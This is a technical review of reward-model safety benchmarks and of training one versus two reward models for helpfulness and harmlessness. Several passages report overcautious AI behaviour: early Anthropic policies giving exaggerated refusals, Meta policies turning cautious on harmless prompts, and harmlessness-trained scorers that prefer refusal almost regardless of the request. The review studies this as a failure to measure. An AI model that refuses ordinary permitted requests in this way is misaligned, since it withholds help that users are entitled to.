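*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to separate a response's content from its style. Its safety part has 284 prompts that call for a refusal and 157 that call for an answer. Each prompt has three versions of the better response and three of the worse one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every better version with every worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt, and chance is again 50%. The better response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons, the styles match in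 the "normal" ones, and the worse response has the more elaborate style in the "hard" ones. A scorer that always preferred the more elaborate style would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. The best model in the paper showed a milder form of this pattern, scoring 89.0% on easy comparisons and 46.6% on hard ones across all domains.

Liu and colleagues took most of their responses from GPT-4o, so that a reward model could not succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. But an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers and GPT-4o wrote the refusals, so when comparing these, a reward model may partly be distinguishing between the two models' writing.

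*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the expected score from random guessing to 25%. The safety part has 450 prompts based on CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model should not simply comply with. The correct response declines, sometimes only in part, and the three wrong ones comply.

Accuracy on pairs of responses isn't comparable to accuracy on lists of four. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response above a wrong one in 90% of comparisons. Given one correct response and three wrong ones, it will pick the correct one 90% of the time if its errors all fall on the same prompts, but only 70% of the time if each error falls on a different prompt.

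*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) grades harmlessness instead of treating it as a choice between refusing and complying. For this, it uses 1,021 prompts from real users that seek harmful content, in 12 categories such as privacy, hate and self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo proposed up to five features of a harmless response to each prompt, then used them to rate the responses on a five-point scale. One refusal can therefore be rated above another, for example if it offers support to someone who mentions self-harm. The ratings produce 7,064 pairs and 1,677 lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and the reward model has to score the winner above all the losers, so random guessing would succeed at most one time in three.

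Finer grading also makes the labels less certain. In a sample that Zhou and colleagues checked, human annotators agreed with 78.0% of RMB's harmlessness labels, compared with 89.1% for RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Format | Chance | Safety part | Accuracy of a scorer that always prefers refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs | 50% | 490 pairs favour refusal, 250 favour answering | 66.2% |
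| RM-Bench | Nine style-crossed pairs per prompt | 50% | 284 prompts favour refusal, 157 favour answering | 64.4% if all prompts count equally, 50% if the two groups do |
| RewardBench 2 | Best of four | 25% | 450 prompts, all favouring the response that declines | 100% |
| RMB | Pairs, and lists of three or more | 50% for pairs, at most 33% for lists | 7,064 pairs and 1,677 lists with graded harmlessness | Unknown, because both responses may be refusals |

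### Which benchmarks are still informative

All four benchmarks predate 2026, but researchers still use at least three of them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports results on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and *AdaJudge* (2026) reports results on RM-Bench. Scores from different papers may not cover the same prompts. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* uses 100 of the 450 safety prompts in RewardBench 2 to develop its method and tests on the other 350.

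RewardBench no longer ranks strong models well. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points higher on it than on RewardBench 2, and suspect that developers have tuned their models to the older benchmark. Its subsets are still useful as a quick check for over-refusal, because in 250 of its pairs the preferred response answers the prompt instead of refusing.

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench overall, but not on safety, where the leading models in the 2025 paper scored almost 97%. It also can't detect over-refusal, because declining is always the correct response to its safety prompts. On RM-Bench, the top average safety score was 95.7% in 2024, which left little room for improvement, so the benchmark's hard comparisons are more informative than that average.

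RMB had the most room for improvement, with a best accuracy of 68.2% on its harmlessness lists in 2024. Newer models probably score higher, but disagreement over the labels may keep the highest achievable accuracy well below 100%.

### What an average can hide

RewardBench's safety section weights every pair equally. A scorer that always prefers the refusal is right on 490 of 740 pairs, or 66.2%, and one that always prefers the answer is right on the other 33.8%. The first scorer does clearly better than chance without having learned anything about which requests are dangerous. A model that was right on two thirds of the pairs where refusing is correct and two thirds of those where answering is correct would get about the same score. Averaging the accuracies of these two groups gives both one-sided scorers 50%, but it's better to report the groups separately.

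Real models differ in the same way. Lambert and colleagues list safety averages of 82.6% for a 12-billion-weight StableLM model and 83.9% for Tulu 2 with 70 billion weights. On the harmless prompts, the StableLM model preferred the answer in only 56.8% of cases, compared with 90.4% for Tulu 2. (Weighting the published subset scores by the number of pairs actually gives averages of 78.1% and 84.5%, another reason to rely on the subsets.)

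An average score across domains can hide a change in the safety score. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, one for a single pass through the data and the other for two passes. With the second pass, the overall score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, from 63.4 to 63.7, but the safety score fell from 88.0 to 78.4.

These benchmarks need a single ranking of the responses, which a multi-head model produces from a weighted combination of its heads' scores. A developer could therefore raise the accuracy on refusal pairs just by giving the harmlessness head more weight. To find out what each head has learned, researchers should test it separately on labels for its own judgement.

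A head may not measure the quality it is named after. Liu and colleagues examined the separate correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a multi-objective model from Nvidia. The correctness score clearly separated better responses from worse ones only in the safety domain, where one response refuses and the other gives harmful information. In mathematics and code, where the differences are subtler, the scores of better and worse responses overlapped heavily.

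### The trade-off in RMB

Zhou and colleagues ranked the top ten reward models on the RMB benchmark by helpfulness and by harmlessness. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.57, which they interpret as a trade-off between the objectives. Eurus-RM-7B, for example, led the dedicated reward models on helpfulness but was average on harmlessness, while Starling-RM-34B showed the opposite pattern.

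These two models differ in backbone and training data as well as in their balance of judgements, and one has about five times as many weights as the other, so comparing them doesn't show that learning one judgement damages the other. Several of the top ten, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are general language models that Zhou and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Some of these judges gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies, which can't be explained by interference inside a jointly trained reward model.

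Selecting the top models can also produce a negative correlation. A model with mediocre helpfulness needs unusually good harmlessness to get a high overall score, and vice versa, so the top models can show a trade-off even if the two abilities are unrelated among reward models in general. Across the 19 models in *RMB*'s main results, the rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is about +0.67 when each is scored as the average of its pair and list accuracies. Models that were better at one judgement therefore tended to be better at the other.

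Ten models is also a very small sample, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

### A fair test of joint training

A test for interference should use specialists that are as similar to the joint model as possible and start from the same backbone. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several backbones on the same combination of two preference datasets. The best one based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 89.8% on safety, and the best one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 79.8%. The choice of backbone can therefore produce a ten-point gap even when the preference data is the same.

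Data and training steps are harder to match between a joint model and a specialist. Suppose there are 20,000 harmlessness pairs and 20,000 helpfulness pairs. A joint model trained once on every pair gets the same harmlessness training as the harmlessness specialist, but its backbone receives twice as many updates. If it stops after the specialist's number of updates, it has been trained on only half of the harmlessness pairs.

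The main comparison is better if, for each judgement, the specialist and the joint model train on the same pairs the same number of times. Training a second specialist for as many total steps as the joint model can then test whether the extra updates matter. The Qwen model's safety score fell ten points after a second pass, which suggests that they can.

A fair comparison also depends on the joint model's loss weights. If the joint model does worse than the harmlessness specialist at one setting, the helpfulness loss may have had too much weight. Researchers can train it at several ratios and plot its accuracy on one judgement against its accuracy on the other. If it doesn't match both specialists at any ratio, the evidence for interference is much stronger. The specialists should get as many tuning runs as the joint model, and researchers should choose settings on separate validation data,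 because picking the best model on the test set favours whichever method had more attempts.

Detecting small differences between reward models requires repeated training runs. At an accuracy of 90% on 250 pairs, the standard error from the limited number of pairs is about 1.9 percentage points. Training adds more random variation, so each setup needs to be run with several seeds, the random starting values that determine details such as the order of the data. Comparing the models pair by pair removes some of the noise because they are all tested on the same prompts.

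Researchers should report both accuracy and calibration for each judgement, separately for the refusal and answering groups. A well-calibrated model agrees with the label on about 80% of the pairs to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. A model that assigns 0.9 to 1,000 pairs but is right on only 750 is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, so it does not measure whether their scale is right. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, but a difference of 1.5 between two responses becomes 3, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred rises from 0.82 to 0.95. Under PPO, doubling the scores also halves the relative strength of the KL penalty. In a multi-head model, doubling one head's scores has the same effect as doubling its aggregation weight. A joint model could therefore match the accuracy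 of separate specialist models and still train a different policy.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 is the closest these benchmarks come to a calibration test. It has 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This tests the relative size of score differences, but not whether the model's probabilities are right. Ties is also separate from the benchmark's safety section.

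Finally, the researcher should train a policy on each reward, using the same starting policy, prompts and PPO settings. Once the scores are on a common scale, the joint model's heads should have the same aggregation weights as the corresponding specialists. The trained policies can then answer the safe and unsafe XSTest prompts. This comparison requires a lot of training. With two judgements, five loss ratios and three seeds, it takes 15 joint models and at least 6 specialists before any policy training begins.

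### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. If its results reliably predicted what happens in training, researchers could skip most of the PPO runs.

RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-n sampling fairly well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the average results had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The tasks included mathematics, coding, instruction following and factual knowledge, but none tested refusals.

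The same team also trained policies with PPO, using 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of general tasks. Nine reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and within this group a better benchmark score brought no consistent gain. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, and the worst lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

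The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy only to 54.5, although it was also the best of the 17 for best-of-n sampling. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which shares the same base model but had different later training. Policies also improved less when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A fair test of joint training should therefore use a backbone closely related to the policy, because a mismatched backbone could hide any difference between the joint model and the specialists.

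Other studies found a weaker link between scores on the original RewardBench and later results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues found that RewardBench scores correlated poorly with best-of-n results, while RMB scores correlated positively, and RMB's lists generally correlated more strongly than its pairs. They did not test reinforcement learning.

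These findings seem to contradict Malik and colleagues, who report a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 over their 17 models. The range of models probably explains much of the difference. Three of the 17 were deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preference labels. Any reasonable benchmark will rank those three at the bottom, but ranking several good reward models is much harder.

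Liu and colleagues included safety when they compared benchmark results with the performance of policies trained by PPO. They used XSTest and ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, alongside mathematics and coding tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both correlations come from only four reward models and combine safety with the other tasks, so they give little indication of how well a safety score alone predicts a policy's refusals.

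## One model or two: choices at Anthropic, Meta and Peking University

Before any of these benchmarks existed, three teams had to choose between training one reward model and training two. In 2022, Anthropic trained a single model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. In 2023, Meta trained two models on different mixtures of the two kinds of data, and a group at Peking University trained two models on separate labels for the same responses.

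### Anthropic's mixed model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built the dataset now known as HH-RLHF for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which counted as the worse one in training. The team collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

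Each comparison came from only one of the two tasks, and which one is usually clear from the user's request, so a single score can fit most of the data. Bai and colleagues suggest that their model may in effect classify the request as reasonable or harmful, then score the response accordingly.

To test how much the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data matter, they trained models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights on 42,000 comparisons each, and varied the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. An accuracy below 50% means that a model has learned something relevant but applies it in the wrong direction. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness data that favours complete answers will also favour the more complete answer to a dangerous request. Models trained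 on a mixture learned both judgements, and the larger the model, the less its accuracy depended on the proportions.

The total number of training comparisons was fixed, so a model trained on an even mixture saw half as many of each kind as a specialist did. A performance gap between the two therefore reflects this difference in data as well as any interference.

A second experiment used all the data and multiplied the harmlessness loss by 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Average accuracy on the two judgements was higher with a loss weight of 2 or 3 than with 1. The dataset used in most of the paper's experiments had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. If every comparison counts equally before weighting, harmlessness makes up 31% of the total at a loss weight of 1, 48% at 2 and 58% at 3, so the better weights roughly balanced the two judgements.

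At a setting of 10, harmlessness has 82% of the weight. Raising the setting from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model but by only 1.5 in the largest. Larger models were therefore less affected, at least by a badly chosen loss weight. But the largest model had 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the comparison is of little help in choosing between, for instance, 8 and 30 billion. It also does not show that a modern mixed model performs as well as specialists, and Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models did not consistently do so.

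Bai and colleagues also mixed in comparisons of summaries, and their large models judged summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness just as well as models trained on the separate datasets did. The difficulty was therefore specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, not a general result of sharing weights among several judgements. Mixing the data also made the model slightly underconfident, whereas the model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated.

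The policies had a more serious problem. At an early stage, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores well on a dangerous request. The data also contained few better replies, because the workers had chosen the more harmful response at each turn of those conversations. The model therefore learned what to avoid but had few examples of what the team called "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

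The team partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. With a single score, they had no aggregation weight to adjust. Anthropic again trained policies on both kinds of data for *Constitutional AI* (2022), to compare them with its newer method.

### Meta's two models

Meta cited Anthropic's findings when it made the opposite choice and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that the two sometimes trade off, which makes it hard for one reward model to do well on both. A single model has to pick the better response and also tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. Meta expected two models to make the learning problem easier.

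Meta trained both of its reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus samples from its safety data and from public datasets. The safety model learned from Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up 10% of the mixture. Meta found that this 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of its safety comparisons. A safety label gives little guidance on such pairs, so the better response is probably often the more helpful one.

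| Reward model | Meta safety test | Meta helpfulness test | Anthropic harmlessness test | Anthropic helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model | 64.5% | 56.2% | 74.7% | 55.4% |
| Helpfulness model | 62.8% | 63.2% | 71.0% | 72.0% |

Each model was better in its own domain, but by unequal margins. On Meta's safety test, the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points behind the safety model, whereas Anthropic's specialized helpfulness models had scored below chance on harmlessness. The safety examples in the helpfulness model's training data probably explain much of that difference. On pairs where annotators had a strong preference, the safety gap widened to 4.4 points (94.3% for the safety model and 89.9% for the helpfulness model). These results compare models trained on two different data mixtures, so they do not show how much accuracy a single model trained on all the data would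 have lost.

Meta's annotators chose between two responses and also recorded whether each was safe. Meta used these safety labels in an auxiliary loss that trained the safety model to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. It needed this loss because it planned to compare the model's score with a fixed threshold, and Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero.

| Safety model | All pairs | Safe response against unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe responses caught |
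|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without auxiliary loss | 63.7% | 93.0% | 56.0% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| With auxiliary loss | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The first four columns give accuracy at ranking pairs, which barely changed. The last column gives the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rose by 17.4 points. A model can also raise this share by giving every response a lower score, so the result would be more convincing alongside the share of safe responses that scored below 0.5. Still, accuracy rose slightly on all three kinds of pair, so the extra loss did not interfere with ranking.

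Meta combined the safety and helpfulness scores into one reward by choosing between them instead of taking a weighted sum. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as one that might elicit an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score. Meta then converted the chosen score back from the 0-to-1 scale and standardised it to keep the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

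In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works and how its masterminds set it up, and the response explains both. The response scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt has a tag, the reward before conversion is 0.21. Without a tag, it is 0.98, because 0.21 is above the threshold of 0.15. If the safety score were 0.14, the reward would be 0.14 with or without a tag. For an untagged prompt, a small error in a safety score near 0.15 can therefore change the reward greatly.

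On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses, so Meta relied on the tags for the rest. On tagged prompts, however, helpfulness had no influence on the reward, so a curt refusal could score as well as a thoughtful one. Meta also noticed that its policies responded more cautiously as it added safety data, even to harmless prompts with alarming words in them, such as one about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

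### A reward and a cost at Peking University

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. A single score could not match both rankings, which is the same contradiction as in the email example.

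The group had introduced this way of labelling in *BeaverTails* (2023), where the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safety label. For the later dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), the group trained some policies with ordinary PPO on one reward model and others with the two-model method from *Safe RLHF*.

That method uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, each a separate copy of LLaMA-7B with a single output. The reward model has the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model has two losses on its one output. If C₁ is the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and C₂ the cost of the other, its loss is

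−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂),

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. (In later rounds both models also had a small penalty on large scores.) The first term ranks the responses. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret them as Bradley–Terry comparisons with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero.

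Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one has a cost of −1. The ranking loss is 0.05 and the classification losses add up to 0.44. If both costs rise by 3, to 5 and 2, the ranking loss stays at 0.05, but the classification losses rise to 2.13 because the safe response now has a positive cost, which classifies it as unsafe. The two losses can also conflict when both responses are unsafe, because ranking pushes the cost of the milder one down and classification pushes it up. Costs of 3 and 1 still rank and classify both responses correctly, so the conflict is over the size of the costs, not their order.

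In the first round of training, the cost model correctly ranked 74.5% of test pairs and classified 95.6% of responses. Classification accuracy fell to about 85% in the next two rounds, after researchers added prompts designed to defeat the previous policy.

The zero point makes it possible to treat safety as a limit. The policy maximises the average reward on condition that the average cost stays at or below a chosen value, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third. A multiplier λ enforces the limit. At each step the policy trains on

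(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ),

and λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the terms used so far, λ sets aggregation weights that adjust themselves while the policy trains. At λ = 0.5, the reward has a weight of 0.67 and the cost one of 0.33. With the settings of the second round and an average cost of −1, λ would rise in one update from 0.5 to 0.52. With an average cost of −5, it would fall to 0.48.

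The limit applies only to the average cost. Dai and colleagues would have preferred a condition on every response, but found that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average −3, so a policy could meet the limit even if one response in ten was clearly harmful.

The policies became much safer. On the group's own evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.1% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.5% for the final model after three rounds. Based on human comparisons of the two models' responses, people would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

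Dai and colleagues made three further comparisons to find out which parts of the method mattered.

- **One overall preference instead of two.** Agreement between annotators was 61.7%, compared with 69.0% for separate helpfulness labels and 66.5% for separate safety labels. A policy trained on the single preference by ordinary PPO became more helpful but gained much less in harmlessness.
- **A plain safety classifier instead of the cost model.** Harmlessness improved much less, which suggests that the ranking loss was doing useful work.
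- **A fixed weight on the cost instead of λ.** The team tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed one objective to the other, and even 1 and 2 gave worse results than the adaptive method, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The objection that Xin and colleagues raised against gradient correction could also be raised against the fixed-weight result. Only two of the seven weights were near a good balance, and the best weight may lie between them or just outside that range. The adaptive method may do better because it finds a suitable weight without a search.

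None of the three comparisons includes a model with a reward head and a cost head on one backbone. The results support using separate labels and separate scores, but they don't show whether the scores need separate networks.

### What the second model costs

At 16-bit precision, each 7-billion-weight model in *Safe RLHF* takes about 14 GB. Policy training needs the policy, a frozen copy of it for the KL penalty, the reward model and the cost model. Together they take 56 GB, not counting the optimiser or the networks that estimate future reward. A second head on a shared backbone would have added about 4,000 weights instead of the cost model's 7 billion. If the reward models were the size of Meta's largest policy, with 70 billion weights, a second one would take another 140 GB.

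The number of forward passes also depends on how the scores are combined. Dai and colleagues need both scores for every sampled response. Meta's switch uses the helpfulness score only when the prompt has no tag and the response meets the safety threshold, so an implementation could skip the second forward pass for all other responses.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | Meta, 2023 | Peking University, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
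| Networks scoring responses | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward passes per response | 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Human labels per pair | One preference | One preference and its strength, plus safety labels in the safety data | Two preferences and two safety labels |
| Ways to change the balance | Retrain the reward model or change the policy's prompts | Change the threshold or the tags | Change the cost limit |

The extra labelling comes more from using separate scores than from using separate networks. Anthropic needed one judgement per pair and could collect its two datasets independently. The Peking University group asked for four judgements per pair, so every pair could train both models. It tested about 200 candidate annotators and kept only 70. Meta relied on volume, with more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own.

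With two scores, Meta could change its threshold, and Dai and colleagues could change their cost limit, without retraining a reward model. Other researchers can also reuse the models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used the reward and cost models released with BeaverTails to relabel 10,000 examples. A two-head model would offer the same flexibility. With any of these designs, though, changing the balance between helpfulness and safety normally means retraining the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) proposes avoiding this by keeping the language model's weights frozen and applying the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text.

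### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still building on the reward-and-cost design. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as well as text, with nearly the same update rule for λ. To address the weakness of an average, other successors replace the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI combines separate safety and helpfulness scores so that a response needs both to earn a high reward. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative to what the user asked for. A bare refusal therefore earns little even when it is completely safe, whereas it could earn the full reward under Meta's rule for tagged prompts. The behaviour OpenAI rewards is close to the "hostage negotiation" that Anthropic could not teach with its data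 in 2022.

OpenAI's two scores could come from two networks or from two heads on one backbone, and the reward design alone does not show which. One developer's account is also not enough to establish what is usual in the industry.

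## Fifty-four reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic, Meta and the Peking University group each chose a design and trained policies with it. Tanwar and Atanasova, at the University of Copenhagen, wanted to measure how much performance a reward model loses when a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models on one or both judgements from the same small backbones, compared them on public benchmarks, and searched the networks for neurons that contribute to both. They conclude that joint training weakens a reward model because helpfulness and harmlessness change the same neurons. Their behavioural results are informative, but their evidence that shared neurons are the cause is much weaker.

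### How they trained and tested the models

The six backbones are the 135-million, 360-million and 1.7-billion-weight versions of SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, and the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, an older family from OpenAI. For each backbone, Tanwar and Atanasova trained a harmlessness specialist, a helpfulness specialist and a mixed model, each with three seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. Each model has one output, and they used ordinary Bradley–Terry training on HH-RLHF to update every weight in the backbone.

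The comparison slightly disadvantages the mixed models. Because the specialists had smaller datasets, they trained on their data twice, while the mixed models trained on theirs once. A mixed model therefore trained on each pair half as often as the matching specialist, so a shortfall may come from less training as well as from interference.

The study also used only one mixture of the two kinds of data. Harmlessness data makes up about 27% of the comparisons Anthropic collected. If the mixed models trained on that whole set, the effective loss weights were about 0.27 for harmlessness and 0.73 for helpfulness.

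Tanwar and Atanasova then evaluated the reward models on 25 tests from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They class eight as harmlessness tests and 17 as helpfulness tests. Chance accuracy is 25% on the five tests from RewardBench 2 and 50% on the rest.

### Specialists that nearly always refuse or nearly always answer

These are the results on the harmlessness tests, averaged over the six backbones and three seeds.

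| Test | Better response | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 88.7% | 11.2% | 31.2% |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| RM-Bench, unsafe prompts | Refusal | 97.4% | 8.3% | 84.0% |
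| RewardBench 2 safety (chance 25%) | Refusal, sometimes partial | 69.7% | 11.1% | 33.4% |
| XSTest, safe prompts | Answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| RM-Bench, safe prompts | Answer | 11.6% | 91.7% | 57.8% |
| Average | | 70.8% | 30.5% | 60.6% |

On every row, one of the specialists beats the mixed model, usually by a wide margin. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign of interference. But the harmlessness specialist wins wherever refusing is right, and the helpfulness specialist wins on the other rows. Refusing is right in six of the eight tests, so a scorer that always preferred the refusal would average 75%, which is higher than the harmlessness specialist's 70.8%.

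XSTest gives a fairer comparison because its safe and unsafe prompts resemble each other. The average of the two halves, weighted equally, is 52.2% for the harmlessness specialist, 51.4% for the helpfulness specialist and 75.0% for the mixed model. On the two halves of RM-Bench, the averages are 54.5%, 50.0% and 70.9%. Only the mixed model learned much about when to refuse, and joint training made the reward model far more useful on these prompts.

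This is probably because only the mixed model is trained on many ordinary and many dangerous requests, so it can learn to tell them apart.

The mixed model preferred the harmful answer to the refusal more often than not on the dangerous requests and on Do Not Answer, and it scored only about eight points above chance on RewardBench 2 safety. This is a serious failure for a safety model, but a loss weight of 0.27 for harmlessness could cause it just as easily as interference could. Anthropic got better average accuracy by giving harmlessness two or three times its natural weight, and Tanwar and Atanasova did not try other weights.

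### When harmlessness training wins at helpfulness

On the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed model averaged 50.3%, only one point below the helpfulness specialist's 51.3%. The harmlessness specialist averaged 43.9%, though it did best on some of the tests.

| Test | Harmlessness specialist | Helpfulness specialist | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy pairs | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| MT-Bench, easy pairs | 36.3% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
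| LLMBar, natural pairs | 44.4% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial: similar instruction | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| LLMBar, adversarial: instruction by GPT-4 | 64.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |
| LLMBar, adversarial: written by hand | 65.5% | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| LLMBar, adversarial: unhelpful output by GPT-4 | 63.7% | 40.7% | 43.4% |
| Focus (chance 25%) | 37.3% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| Factuality (chance 25%) | 32.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% |
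| Precise instructions (chance 25%) | 26.3% | 23.3% | 22.6% |

LLMBar tests whether a scorer can tell which response follows the instruction. In its adversarial sets, the worse response looks helpful but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to such responses.

A simpler explanation is that the harmlessness specialist has roughly the opposite preferences. On the easy AlpacaEval pairs, which set GPT-4 Turbo against the much weaker Alpaca 7B, it scored the better answer higher only 17.8% of the time. A scorer that generally gives good-looking answers lower scores will do badly on ordinary pairs and well on pairs where the good-looking answer is wrong.

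Reversing the helpfulness specialist's scores shows how little skill this takes. Ignoring ties, the reversed scores would have accuracies of 76.5%, 77.2%, 79.3% and 59.3% on the four adversarial LLMBar sets, in the order of the table, beating the harmlessness specialist on three of them. The advantages on Factuality and Precise instructions are also small, and all three models are within eight points of chance there. Focus is better evidence of some real robustness, because the right response has to beat three others, but a strong enough bias against the wrong responses would also produce this result.

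### The gap shrinks in the largest model

Results vary widely across the six backbones, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each specialist's HH-RLHF accuracy on its own kind of pair and the mixed model's accuracy on both kinds together. The other columns compare the mixed model with the matching specialist on the public tests.

| Backbone | HH-RLHF: harmlessness / helpfulness / mixed | Harmlessness tests: specialist / mixed | Helpfulness tests: specialist / mixed |
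|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.6 / 70.3 / 64.4 | 69.3 / 50.7 | 50.9 / 50.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.3 / 72.8 / 68.5 | 71.1 / 62.8 | 52.8 / 51.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 73.8 / 74.5 / 73.2 | 72.5 / 72.1 | 58.3 / 57.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 70.3 / 69.2 / 64.9 | 70.5 / 57.3 | 47.9 / 46.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 72.0 / 71.3 / 68.2 | 71.0 / 61.9 | 49.9 / 50.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 72.1 / 69.1 / 64.7 | 70.5 / 58.9 | 48.1 / 46.2 |

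In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's deficit shrinks as model size increases, from about six points to about four and then about one on HH-RLHF, and from 18.6 points to 8.3 and then 0.4 on the harmlessness tests. Anthropic had also found that mixed data hurts larger models less. The GPT-2 family doesn't show a steady trend, but the large version's HH-RLHF results varied much more between seeds than those of the other mixed models.

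The two models behave differently despite their near tie at 1.7 billion weights. On the safe XSTest prompts, the mixed model scored 68.1% and the harmlessness specialist 4.4%, while on the unsafe ones they scored 98.1% and 99.8%. On Do Not Answer, the mixed model still reached only 41.2%, compared with the specialist's 91.7%.

Many reward models in use have several billion weights or more. The study includes no model above 1.7 billion, partly because updating every weight takes a lot of compute. Its average results are therefore weak evidence of whether a mixed model with 8 billion weights would have the same problem.

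### Retention and score margins

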